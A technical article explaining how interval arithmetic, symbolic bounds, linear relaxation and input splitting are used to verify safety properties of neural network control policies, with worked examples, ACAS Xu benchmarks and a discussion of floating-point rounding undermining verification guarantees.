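# Verifying neural network policies with interval arithmetic and input splitting

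## What is checked, and why test runs are not enough

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about a trained network for whole ranges of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tried. One group of methods uses interval arithmetic, which works on ranges instead of single numbers. Given a range for every sensor reading, these methods calculate a range that must contain every output the network can produce for those readings. If the output range is too wide to show whether the statement is true, they split the input range into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each.

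The networks being verified are policies that control machines. A policy takes a description of the situation and scores the available actions, and the machine takes the action with the highest score. Most of these networks are trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) worked with a typical policy network. It controls a TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. At each step the network receives nine numbers: seven distance readings from laser sensors spaced 30° apart, each with a range of one metre, plus the angle and distance to the target. These pass through two layers of 16 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before it and replaces a negative result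 with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The network then outputs three scores, one each for moving forward, turning left and turning right.

The same readings always give the same action, so there is a definite answer to whether the robot will ever drive at a wall it has detected. But the readings are real numbers, so nobody can try all of them.

### Boxes, properties and verdicts

A smaller example comes from Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the verification tool ProVe. A vehicle has four distance readings, $x_0$ to $x_3$, on a scale where 1 means that nothing stands within a metre. Reading $x_0$ looks right and $x_1$ looks left. The network has two outputs, $y_0$ for turning right and $y_1$ for turning left. Suppose that 0.07 m is the shortest distance at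 which the vehicle, at top speed, can still avoid an obstacle by turning the other way. The rule is then: if there is an obstacle within 0.07 m on the right and the other directions are clear, never turn right. Formally,

$$x_0 \in [0,\,0.07],\quad x_1, x_2, x_3 \in (0.07,\,1] \;\Rightarrow\; y_0 < y_1 .$$

The part before the arrow is a box, a set of inputs defined by one interval for each input variable. (Papers also call it an area, a domain or a hyperrectangle.) This box covers 0.07 × 0.93³, or about 5.6 per cent, of all possible readings. The whole line is a property, a rule of the form "for every input in this box, the policy does not choose this action". The English sentence left "clear" vague, but here it means farther than 0.07 m, so a wall 8 cm to the left counts as clear.

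Corsi and colleagues word their rule as "always turn left", which with two actions comes to the same thing. With more actions it does not. For a box $B$, an action $a$ to avoid and an action $b$ to insist on, the two rules are

$$\text{never } a:\quad y_a(x) < \max_{j \neq a} y_j(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in B,$$

$$\text{always } b:\quad y_b(x) > y_j(x) \quad \text{for all } j \neq b \text{ and all } x \in B.$$

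Requiring a network never to choose a given action is a much weaker demand than requiring it always to choose one. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, checked a network with twelve outputs that controls a robot arm. When a joint is at its left limit, the network must not rotate it further left. This holds if at least one of the other eleven outputs scores higher than the output for that rotation.

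Suppose we have computed bounds on the vehicle's two scores over a box, so that $y_0$ lies in $[a, b]$ and $y_1$ lies in $[c, d]$. If $b < c$, turning right scores lower than turning left at every point in the box, and the verdict is *proved*. If $d < a$, turning right scores higher at every point, and the verdict is *violated*. If the two ranges overlap, the verdict is *undecided*, because the rule may hold in all, part, or none of the box.

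Proving a property requires covering every piece of the box, but a single failing input refutes it. A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) use the word in this sense in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. The labels SAT and UNSAT are common in this literature but best avoided, because the ProVe paper uses SAT for a property that holds, while Amir and colleagues use it for one that fails.

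Checking a property this way requires the network's weights but no model of the robot's surroundings, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) notes about ProVe. Without such a model, each result covers only a single decision.

### Why a range for each output is not enough

Interval methods for networks grew up around a different sort of property, one in which an output has to stay within fixed limits:

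$$x_0 \in [a_0, b_0],\ \dots,\ x_n \in [a_n, b_n] \;\Rightarrow\; y_j \in [c, d].$$

This check suits an output with a physical meaning, such as a motor speed that must not exceed a set value. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) still uses it, computing guaranteed bounds on a navigation policy's outputs when the observations may be off by a limited amount.

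A policy that takes the highest-scored action depends only on how the scores rank, and computing a separate range for each score can hide that ranking. For example, let the input $x$ be between 0 and 1, with scores $y_0 = x$ and $y_1 = x + 0.1$, where $y_1$ is the score for turning left. Turning left always wins by 0.1, yet the ranges of the two scores, [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1], overlap almost entirely. These ranges are already exact, so better bounds can't separate them, but splitting the input can. If we split the input interval into eleven equal pieces, each is narrower than 0.1, so the two ranges don't overlap on any piece.

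Corsi and colleagues present the comparison between outputs as a new formulation. That is fair for interval tools, but it was less new in the wider field. The general form in Liu and colleagues' survey already covers rankings, and their example is a classifier in which the right label must outscore all others. The ProVe paper acknowledges that the range form can handle simple decisions if somebody modifies the network by hand, for instance by adding an output for the difference between two scores. ProVe's contribution is a practical way of checking rankings over very large boxes.

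### What good test results leave out

The usual measures of a policy are its average reward and its success rate over a number of runs. Both depend only on the situations that occurred in those runs. In the TurtleBot study, the reward at each step was three times the progress towards the target, minus 0.001, plus 1 for arriving or minus 1 for a collision. A collision that never occurred in training therefore had no effect on the policy's reward.

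Amir and colleagues trained policies for this robot with three standard algorithms and kept 780 that had reached a success rate of at least 96 per cent. Those success rates gave little reason to choose one policy over another. The researchers then checked three collision properties, each covering a case where an obstacle is ahead or slightly to one side and the robot is free to turn in another direction. For 752 of the 780 policies, there were readings at which the robot would still drive forward. All 260 policies trained with DDQN failed, compared with 236 of the 260 trained with PPO. After the researchers added three more properties, which rule out turning on the spot forever, only two policies satisfied all six. They also reproduced failures on a physical robot.

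Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 250 policies for the simple task of moving through a two-dimensional world without hitting anything, and picked the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but verification found unsafe inputs for all of them.

A hundred trials without a collision are weak evidence anyway. A later table in the same paper gives collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent for policies with the same five seed numbers. If these are percentages of runs, each policy had a better than even chance of finishing 100 runs without a collision. Being 95 per cent sure that a policy fails in fewer than one run in a thousand requires about 3,000 runs without a failure, and even then the assurance covers only the conditions tested.

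More runs also tend to revisit the same states. The ProVe paper illustrates this with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. One half of the figure plots the states that came up most often over 10,000 episodes, and the other half plots the states in which the policy breaks a safety property, which lie where the policy rarely goes. This is expected, because the CartPole properties in the 2020 paper concern a pole close to its angle limit, where the cart should push to bring it upright, and a competent policy seldom lets the pole lean that far. The figure gives no counts, so it does not establish how rarely the policy reaches the unsafe states, but it does explain how 10,000 episodes can leave a policy's worst decisions almost untested.

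Training for reward can make a policy less safe. In the 2020 navigation experiments, policies that already reliably reached their targets then learned shorter paths, closer to the obstacles. Their compliance with the safety properties dropped while their success rate stayed high.

Deliberate searches find more failures than random runs but still miss some. Amir and colleagues tried gradient-based attacks, which adjust the inputs step by step in whatever direction brings the network closer to the bad action. The attacks found 1,421 collision violations, while verification found 2,126. An attack that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, because it may not have tried the input that causes one.

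### Why a yes or no says little

Verification also has a weakness, which is that most tools return a single answer for the whole box. They report either that the property holds or that it fails, with an input that breaks it. This is often enough for a narrow box around one known situation, but rules about general behavior need much larger boxes. The property for the robot arm fixes only one of the nine inputs, the angle of the joint at its limit. The other eight range over nearly all their values, because the joint must not turn the wrong way whatever the rest of the arm is doing.

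Nearly every trained policy fails somewhere in a box of that size. Corsi and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of policies with near-perfect test results and found none that was safe over the entire input domain. A yes-or-no check would therefore reject all of these policies, without distinguishing one that fails on a ten-thousandth of the box from one that fails on half of it.

A yes-or-no answer can still be useful when there are many candidates, as when two out of 780 passed, but it can't rank the other 778. ProVe therefore splits the box until each piece has a verdict or is too small to split further. It then reports the violation rate, which is the share of the box's volume where the rule fails. The pieces also show where the failures are. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes practical uses for this information,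 including extra training in the risky regions and fallback behaviour that keeps the machine out of them.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Many of the measurements in this field come from one set of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal turns. The original system looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and these need less than 3 MB.

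*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification tool of the same name, describes the design. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, one per advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong turn is 3° per second. There are 45 networks because the choice of network depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) lists the nine time values, which run from 0 to 100 in uneven steps.

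ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score rather than the highest, so "never advise this" means that that advisory's score must not be the lowest of the five.

Such systems had earlier been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* considers this insufficient to prove the networks free of faults and checks ten properties instead. Two of them require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks tested. Another requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so a failed check can mean that the property was wrong rather than the network. Checking was also slow. The first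 property alone took 394,517 seconds, about 110 hours, on the 41 networks where the tool finished, and the tool ran out of time on four more.

That made ACAS Xu a natural benchmark for faster tools. It is now an easier one. Marzari and colleagues find that many current methods perform similarly on it and differ only on other reinforcement learning tasks. HCAS (or HorizontalCAS) and VCAS are separate systems from ACAS Xu. They are open-source proof-of-concept networks for horizontal and vertical advice, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes them as inspired by early prototypes of the ACAS X family. ProVe's speed tests use the standard ACAS Xu properties, but its collision test uses HorizontalCAS.

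### Where the method comes from

Ramon Moore developed interval arithmetic in the early 1960s to track errors in computer calculations. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella applied it to neural networks in a tool called NeVer, which did not scale to large networks. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, which tightened the bounds by carrying formulas in terms of the inputs through the network and by splitting the input. Its successor, Neurify, followed the same year. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli applied the approach to policies in 2020. Their first version estimated the output ranges from sampled points, which is fast but can miss the extremes and so is not sound. In 2021 ProVe replaced the estimates with computed interval bounds and ran the work in parallel on a graphics processor.

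## How interval arithmetic bounds a network's outputs

In interval arithmetic, $[l, u]$ stands for a number known only to lie between $l$ and $u$. Three rules give the smallest interval that contains every possible result:

$$[l_1,u_1]+[l_2,u_2]=[l_1+l_2,\;u_1+u_2]$$

$$[l_1,u_1]-[l_2,u_2]=[l_1-u_2,\;u_1-l_2]$$

$$k\,[l,u]=[kl,\,ku]\ \text{ if } k\ge 0,\qquad k\,[l,u]=[ku,\,kl]\ \text{ if } k<0$$

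Multiplying an interval by a negative number swaps its ends, because the largest value of $x$ gives the smallest value of $-x$. Bounding a policy network's outputs requires few other rules.

### The layer step

Each neuron also adds a constant, the bias, to its weighted sum before it applies an activation function such as ReLU. Suppose we already have lower bounds $l$ and upper bounds $u$ for the previous layer. The weighted sum is largest when every value with a positive weight is at its upper bound and every value with a negative weight is at its lower bound. For a layer with weight matrix $W$ and biases $c$, the bounds on the sums are therefore

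$$l' = \max(W,0)\,l+\min(W,0)\,u+c,$$

$$u' = \max(W,0)\,u+\min(W,0)\,l+c.$$

Here $\max(W,0)$ keeps the positive weights and sets the rest to zero, and $\min(W,0)$ keeps the negative ones. Corsi and colleagues use this step in ProVe.

Next, we apply the activation function to the interval $[l', u']$. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its lowest value on the interval is at $l'$ and its highest is at $u'$, and applying ReLU to these two ends gives the new interval. The same method works for sigmoid and tanh. For a function that only decreases, we swap the ends. The method doesn't work for GeLU, which dips below zero before it rises, so its lowest value on the interval may lie between the ends.

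The calculation is sound because each step keeps every value that the network can produce. The first step finds each neuron's exact lowest and highest values over the input box. These ranges form the sides of a new box that contains all the true values of the first layer. The second step does the same with the new box, and so on up to the outputs. The new boxes may also contain combinations of values that no input produces.

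*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, the ReluVal paper, gives another proof that the interval computed for a box of inputs contains the network's output at every point in the box. If we shrink the input intervals, the new output intervals lie within the old ones. If we shrink the input intervals to a single point, the calculation returns the network's ordinary output at that point, so that output must lie within the interval computed for the whole box.

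### A toy network

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and two scores:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

The rule is that $a$ never scores above $b$, so $b-a \ge 0$. It does not hold everywhere in the box, since at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ the scores are $a=2$ and $b=1$.

The layer step puts $2x_1-x_2$ in $[-1,2]$, which ReLU turns into $[0,2]$. It puts $x_1+x_2$ in $[0,2]$, which ReLU leaves alone. Both ranges are exact. Subtracting them gives

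$$b-a\in[0,2]-[0,2]=[-2,2].$$

The true range is $[-1, 1.5]$. The lowest value occurs at $(1,0)$ and the highest at $(0.5,1)$, where $a=0$ and $b=1.5$.

For the difference to be −2, score $a$ would have to be 2 while $b$ is 0, but $a$ is 2 only when $x_1=1$, and $b$ is 0 only when $x_1=0$. The upper end is also unreachable, because it requires $b$ to be 2 while $a$ is 0, and $b$ is 2 only at $(1,1)$, where $a$ is 1. The subtraction rule ignores the fact that both scores depend on the same $x_1$ and $x_2$. This is called the dependency problem. In the simplest case, the rule gives $[-1,1]$ for $x-x$ when $x$ is in $[0,1]$, although the answer is always zero.

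Overestimation is the gap between the computed range and the true one. It begins when a later layer combines neurons that share inputs, which in a fully connected network happens from the second layer on. It can't arise in the first layer because each sum there uses each input only once.

When the scores come straight from a linear layer, as they do in many policies, we can partly fix the dependence problem with little computation. We subtract one score's weights from the other's and bound the difference as a single sum, instead of bounding the two scores separately and subtracting the ranges. Each value in the last hidden layer then appears only once. For the earlier example with scores $x$ and $x+0.1$, this gives a difference of 0.1 without splitting. But it removes only the dependence in the final layer, and it doesn't help the toy network, whose scores pass through ReLU first.

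### How the width grows

The layer step also shows how fast the intervals widen. Subtracting the formula for $l'$ from the one for $u'$ cancels the biases and leaves, for neuron $i$,

$$u'_i-l'_i=\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,(u_j-l_j)\;\le\;\Big(\sum_j|W_{ij}|\Big)\,\max_j\,(u_j-l_j).$$

The sum in brackets adds up the sizes of the weights in one row of the matrix, ignoring their signs. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never widen an interval, because none of them has a slope above 1. Repeating the argument for all $L$ layers gives

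$$\text{output width}\;\le\;\text{input width}\times\prod_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\max_i\sum_j|W^{(k)}_{ij}|\Big).$$

In the toy network, the first layer's largest row sum is $2+1=3$. The subtraction $b-a$ acts as a second layer with row sum 2, so the bound on the width is 6. The interval we computed is narrower, with width 4, because ReLU cut off part of the range of $a$. The true width is 2.5.

The product can become very large in a deep network. For example, a network of the ACAS Xu shape has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. If every weight had absolute value 0.1, the first layer would have a row sum of 0.5 and the six that follow would have row sums of 5. The product would be about 7,800, so input intervals of width 0.01 could give output intervals of width 78. The network's real outputs would usually vary far less, because positive and negative weights partly cancel and the formula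 ignores their signs.

Wider layers have a similar effect, since they make the rows longer. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied plain intervals to three networks that recognise handwritten digits, letting every pixel of 100 images vary by up to a set amount. Each network had two hidden layers. The output intervals had an average width of 112 with 24 neurons per layer, 230 with 50, and 1,271 with 512.

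The same formula also explains why small boxes are easier. The bound is proportional to the input width, so halving every side of the box halves it. The overestimation can't be larger than the computed width, so it shrinks towards zero too. The ReluVal paper states this as a theorem. If we cut each input's range into $N$ equal parts, the overestimation is at most

$$\frac{2L_F\,w}{N},$$

where $w$ is the width of the original box and $L_F$ is any number for which the computed output width never exceeds $L_F$ times the input width. The product of row sums is one such number. This is what makes splitting the box worthwhile, although with several inputs the number of pieces rises much faster than $N$.

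### Keeping the inputs in the formula

ReluVal addresses this problem by delaying numerical evaluation. It gives each neuron symbolic bounds, which are expressions in the inputs such as $2x_1-x_2$. When the network subtracts one expression from another, their shared terms cancel.

The toy network shows the benefit on the sub-box $[0.5,1]\times[0.5,1]$. Plain intervals put $2x_1-x_2$ in $[0,1.5]$ and $x_1+x_2$ in $[1,2]$, so

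$$b-a\in[1,2]-[0,1.5]=[-0.5,\,2].$$

The lower end is negative and the rule stays undecided. But neither sum is ever negative on this sub-box, so both pass through ReLU unchanged, and

$$b-a=(x_1+x_2)-(2x_1-x_2)=2x_2-x_1.$$

Each input now appears only once in the expression. The expression is smallest at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0.5$ and largest at $x_1=0.5$, $x_2=1$, so its range is $[0,1.5]$. This range proves the rule, with a tie at the corner where the expression equals 0.

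If no ReLU switches between active and inactive inside the box, the network is linear there and symbolic bounds are exact. Plain intervals then lose accuracy only because they drop the signs of the weights before combining paths. In this example, the combined weights of $b-a$ are −1 and 2, whose absolute values sum to 3, so a box of side 0.5 gives a width of 1.5. With plain intervals, the absolute values are summed over each path separately, which gives 5 and a width of 2.5.

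The difficulty is a neuron whose sum can be negative for some inputs in the box and positive for others. ReLU changes only the negative values, so no single linear expression describes the result. ReluVal handles each neuron as follows, where $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values of its sum:

- If $l\ge 0$, the expression passes through unchanged.
- If $u\le 0$, the neuron outputs zero.
- If $l<0<u$, ReluVal generally gives up the expression and uses the plain interval $[0,u]$.

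In the last case, the neuron is often called unstable. On the toy network's whole box, the sum for $a$ ranges over $[-1,2]$, so its neuron is unstable and ReluVal replaces the neuron's output with the interval $[0,2]$. This leaves no terms in $a$ to cancel with those in $b$, so the bounds on $b-a$ are $[-2,2]$ again.

How much symbolic bounds help therefore depends on how many neurons are unstable, which depends on the size of the box. The ReluVal paper reports that symbolic bounds removed an average of 85.67 per cent of the overestimation across the networks and boxes it tested. But very large boxes, like those of the behavioural rules in the previous section, leave more neurons unstable.

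### Replacing ReLU with two lines

Neurify, from the same group, keeps some of the dependence even for an unstable neuron. It encloses ReLU between two straight lines, a technique called linear relaxation. If the neuron's sum $z$ lies in $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, then

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The upper line joins the two endpoints of the ReLU curve on this interval. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Both bounds are still expressions in the inputs because $z$ is, so they can cancel against other expressions later. The largest error is $-lu/(u-l)$, compared with up to $u$ for the plain interval $[0,u]$.

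For the toy network's whole box, $l=-1$ and $u=2$, so both slopes are $2/3$ and the largest error falls from 2 to $2/3$. Replacing $a$ with its upper line gives a lower bound on $b-a$:

$$b-a\;\ge\;(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac23(2x_1-x_2+1)=\tfrac13(5x_2-x_1-2).$$

This is never below −1, the true minimum. Replacing $a$ with its lower line gives an upper bound of $\tfrac13(5x_2-x_1)$, which is at most about 1.67, while the true maximum is 1.5.

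On the three digit-recognition networks, Wang and colleagues found that linear relaxation cut the average output widths from 112, 230 and 1,271 to 52, 102 and 624, a reduction of 51 to 56 per cent. The paper reports improvements of more than 100 per cent because it measures them against the new, smaller widths. The reduction is useful, but the bounds for the largest network are still very wide.

Most current verifiers of this type belong to the CROWN family. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) explains how CROWN works. CROWN first finds a range for every hidden neuron, for instance with plain intervals. Then it works backwards from the output, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Along the way, it replaces each unstable ReLU with its upper or lower bounding line, depending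 on the sign of the weight that follows. The resulting linear expression is easy to minimize because each input can be set to one end of its interval.

The lower line in CROWN need not have Neurify's slope. Any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound on ReLU, and α-CROWN, a later version, searches for good values. For the toy network the upper bound becomes

$$b-a\;\le\;(x_1+x_2)-\alpha(2x_1-x_2)=(1-2\alpha)\,x_1+(1+\alpha)\,x_2.$$

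With $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$ this can reach 2. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the $x_1$ term disappears and the bound is 1.5, exactly the true maximum.

| Bounds on $b-a$ | Whole box | Sub-box $[0.5,1]\times[0.5,1]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | $[-2,\,2]$ | $[-0.5,\,2]$ |
| Symbolic bounds (ReluVal) | $[-2,\,2]$ | $[0,\,1.5]$ |
| Linear relaxation (Neurify) | $[-1,\,1.67]$ | $[0,\,1.5]$ |
| Linear relaxation with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ | $[-1,\,1.5]$ | $[0,\,1.5]$ |
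| True range | $[-1,\,1.5]$ | $[0,\,1.5]$ |

A network with one unstable neuron is an easy case, and bounds are rarely exact in larger networks. Marzari and colleagues analyse a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, whose true output range is about $[-33, 18.9]$. Plain interval arithmetic gives $[-56, 32]$. CROWN with $\alpha=0$ gives $[-42, 24.3]$, which removes about 60 per cent of the excess width of the plain interval bounds.

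The toy rule holds in one part of the box and fails in another, so even exact bounds over the whole box can't settle it. Separating the two parts requires splitting the box.

### What tighter bounds cost

Computing plain interval bounds takes about twice as many multiplications as running the network once, because each weight is used once for the lower bound and once for the upper. Symbolic bounds take roughly ten times more work than that for a policy with nine inputs, since each bound is a list of nine coefficients and a constant. For an image with 784 pixels, the list has 785 entries. CROWN's backward pass avoids carrying these lists forward, but it first requires a range for every hidden neuron. Getting those ranges from plain intervals takes little computation but makes the final bounds looser. Running a separate backward pass for each layer gives tighter ranges, but the number of layer-by-layer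 steps then grows with the square of the depth.

The extra work often reduces the total running time, because the verifier can settle larger boxes with tighter bounds. On the first ACAS Xu property, Wang and colleagues report 14,603 seconds for ReluVal and 459 for Neurify. Linear relaxation accounts for only part of that gain, since Neurify also refines its bounds differently. On one very easy property, Neurify was slightly slower, taking 0.13 seconds to ReluVal's 0.10.

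Corsi and colleagues chose plain intervals for ProVe in 2021 and relied on splitting to make up for the looser bounds. They avoided symbolic methods because these were hard to run in parallel and required piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. Both objections are now out of date. Marzari and colleagues describe CROWN-type methods that run on graphics processors, and the approach extends to tanh, sigmoid and GeLU. Plain intervals are still simpler to program, need less computation per box, and accept any monotone activation without specially derived linear bounds. Whether plain intervals are the better choice depends on how many more boxes they need.

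### Rounding and the network that actually runs

Everything above assumes exact arithmetic, but computers usually run networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits (24 in the 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format) and round the result of each operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes the effect of rounding when the verifier calculates its bounds from its effect when the network runs.

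The standard way to handle the verifier's own rounding errors is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the exact result. ReluVal does this with 32-bit numbers. Its developers also found that some of the failures Reluplex had reported were false alarms caused by rounding.

Outward rounding makes intervals slightly wider, which can change the verdict when a bound is exactly at the threshold. On the toy sub-box, the lower bound on $b-a$ was exactly 0. The proof still holds there because a computer can represent the weights and corners exactly. With the long decimals of a trained network, the same bound might come out just below zero, leaving the verdict undecided. That would be reasonable, since the two scores tie at one corner and a tiny error could reverse their order.

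The rounding in the running network is harder to deal with, because the result depends on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic,

$$2^{24}+1-2^{24}=0,\qquad 2^{24}-2^{24}+1=1,$$

when we work from left to right. The number $2^{24}+1$ needs 25 binary digits, so it rounds back to $2^{24}$ and the 1 is lost. Different libraries and processors add the terms of a neuron's sum in different orders, and some change the order from one run to the next.

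*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that intervals with outward rounding contain the deployed network's actual output if the verifier uses the same precision as the network and adds the terms in the same order. If the order is unknown, they may not. One of the paper's examples adds 512 ones, then $2^{53}$, then $-2^{53}$, in 64-bit arithmetic. In that order the calculation is exact, so the interval contains only 512. A processor that starts with $2^{53}$ and then adds the ones separately loses them all to rounding and returns 0.

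To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues hid such sums inside a digit-recognition network to trigger wrong behaviour in certain computing environments. They tried ten verifier configurations, including plain interval, CROWN-type and other relaxation methods. One altered network was 98.11 per cent accurate on a graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time, but 0.11 per cent accurate when it handled one. All ten configurations caught this network, but they all missed two others, one triggered by a change of precision and the other by a rare order of addition.

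Those networks were deliberately built to deceive, so the results are weak evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof by accident. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, left the weights unchanged and chose the inputs. They took images that the verifier MIPVerify had classified as safe from small changes, and darkened each one until it was only just safe. They then looked for a small change that would alter the running network's answer, and found one in 82 of 320 cases. The count depended heavily on the routine that ran the network, ranging from 8 of 64 cases with one graphics-processor method to 32 of 64 with another.

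Overestimation happens to give some protection here. Jia and Rinard also gave CROWN the 32 original digit images and the darkened versions. It proved 29 of the originals safe but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds were inconclusive for cases so close to the limit. They could still fool CROWN by designing the network's weights. Part of that attack relied on the way verifiers merge several layers into one set of weights, which is exact in algebra but rounds differently from the original layers. Subtracting the weights of two scores requires the same caution.

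The evidence on ordinary inputs is mixed. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (*Getting a-Round Guarantees*, 2022) found failures for unaltered test images within the range certified as safe. Murray tested a verifier that calculates with exact fractions and found no such failures for three normally trained image networks at the usual sizes of change. Murray attributes Jin and colleagues' failures to rounding in the verifier, which would explain the difference. When Murray altered one network's weights to magnify its rounding errors, 24 of the 9,549 certificates for that network were false, though the network's accuracy barely changed.

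For a normally trained policy, rounding probably matters only where two scores almost tie, but a guarantee still has to cover those cases. One way is to require $b-a$ to exceed a proven limit on the rounding error, not just zero, which is essentially what Murray's method does. Jia and Rinard point out that guessing a margin isn't enough, because the error can be much larger in some networks than in others.

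How many certificates are lost by adding a proper margin depends on the number format. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither Murray's method nor the relaxation method DeepPoly lost any. In 32-bit arithmetic, the share of test images that DeepPoly could prove safe fell from 97.09 to 96.73 per cent on a digit network and from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent on a network for colour photographs. A small policy can often use 64-bit arithmetic and a fixed order of addition, and Szász and colleagues' guarantee for intervals holds under these conditions.

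The choice of activation also affects rounding. ReLU only compares a number with zero, so it adds no rounding error. SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ increases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. Evaluating the 32-bit version only at the two ends of an interval can therefore miss its smallest or largest value on that interval.

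Many leading verifiers ignore rounding error. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV among those that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. A property they report as proved may therefore not hold for the network as it runs in floating point.

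## Splitting the box until each piece has a verdict

Once we have bounds on a policy's scores, we can check a rule just by comparing them. If the score of action $i$ lies in $[l_i,u_i]$ over some box and the score of action $j$ lies in $[l_j,u_j]$, then $u_i<l_j$ means the policy never chooses action $i$ there. This test often fails to prove a true rule, though, and tighter bounds don't always help.

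### Exact ranges that still overlap

In the first section, the exact ranges of the scores $x$ and $x+0.1$ overlapped, although one score always won. The same happens in a policy whose last hidden layer has a single neuron with value $h$ between 1 and 2. The scores are $y_0=2h$ and $y_1=3h$, so action 1 always wins by at least 1, but their exact ranges, $[2,4]$ and $[3,6]$, overlap between 3 and 4.

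Splitting the input, as Corsi and colleagues did in their 2020 paper, works here too. The test succeeds on a piece $[p,q]$ of the range of $h$ when $2q<3p$. If we halve $[1,2]$, the test succeeds on $[1.5,2]$ but not on $[1,1.5]$, where the score ranges $[2,3]$ and $[3,4.5]$ touch at 3. After one more cut of $[1,1.5]$, the rule holds on all three pieces.

Subtracting one score's weights from the other's, as in the previous section, settles the example without any cut. We can add the result to the network as a difference neuron:

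$$d=y_1-y_0=(3-2)h=h\in[1,2].$$

The difference is always positive, which proves the rule. Subtracting the two score ranges instead would give $[3,6]-[2,4]=[-1,4]$ and leave it open.

The difference neuron settles every box that the comparison test settles, because its lower bound is never below $l_j-u_i$. It adds one row of weights for each pair of actions. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi's doctoral thesis (2023), describes a general version that appends a layer encoding the property. The property holds if none of the new outputs is ever negative. For example, if the property is that $y_0$ stays between 4 and 6, the layer computes $y_0-4$ and $6-y_0$.

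ProVe instead compares the separate score ranges and relies on splitting, which deeper networks usually need even with a difference neuron.

### Rules with several actions

For the rule "never choose action $i$", the tests are

$$\text{proved:}\quad u_i<\max_{j\ne i} l_j,\qquad\qquad \text{violated:}\quad l_i>\max_{j\ne i} u_j .$$

To prove the rule "never choose action $i$" on a sub-box, we need one alternative that outscores action $i$ throughout the sub-box, while a violation requires action $i$ to outscore every alternative. Using difference neurons $d_j=y_j-y_i$, we can prove the rule if some $d_j$ has a positive lower bound and establish a violation if every $d_j$ has a negative upper bound. If neither check succeeds, the sub-box is undecided. For the rule "always choose action $b$", a proof must show that $b$ outscores every alternative, and a violation requires only one alternative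 that outscores $b$.

The proof condition is stricter than the rule because it requires the same alternative to outscore the forbidden action at every point in the box. Suppose the forbidden action always scores 0.4 and two others score $h$ and $1-h$, with $h$ between 0 and 1. One of the two always scores at least 0.5, so the policy never chooses the forbidden action. But each scores 0 somewhere in the box, so neither outscores the forbidden action everywhere, and the box is undecided. If we split the box at $h=0.5$, the action scoring $1-h$ outscores the forbidden action throughout the left half, and the action scoring $h$ does so throughout the right.

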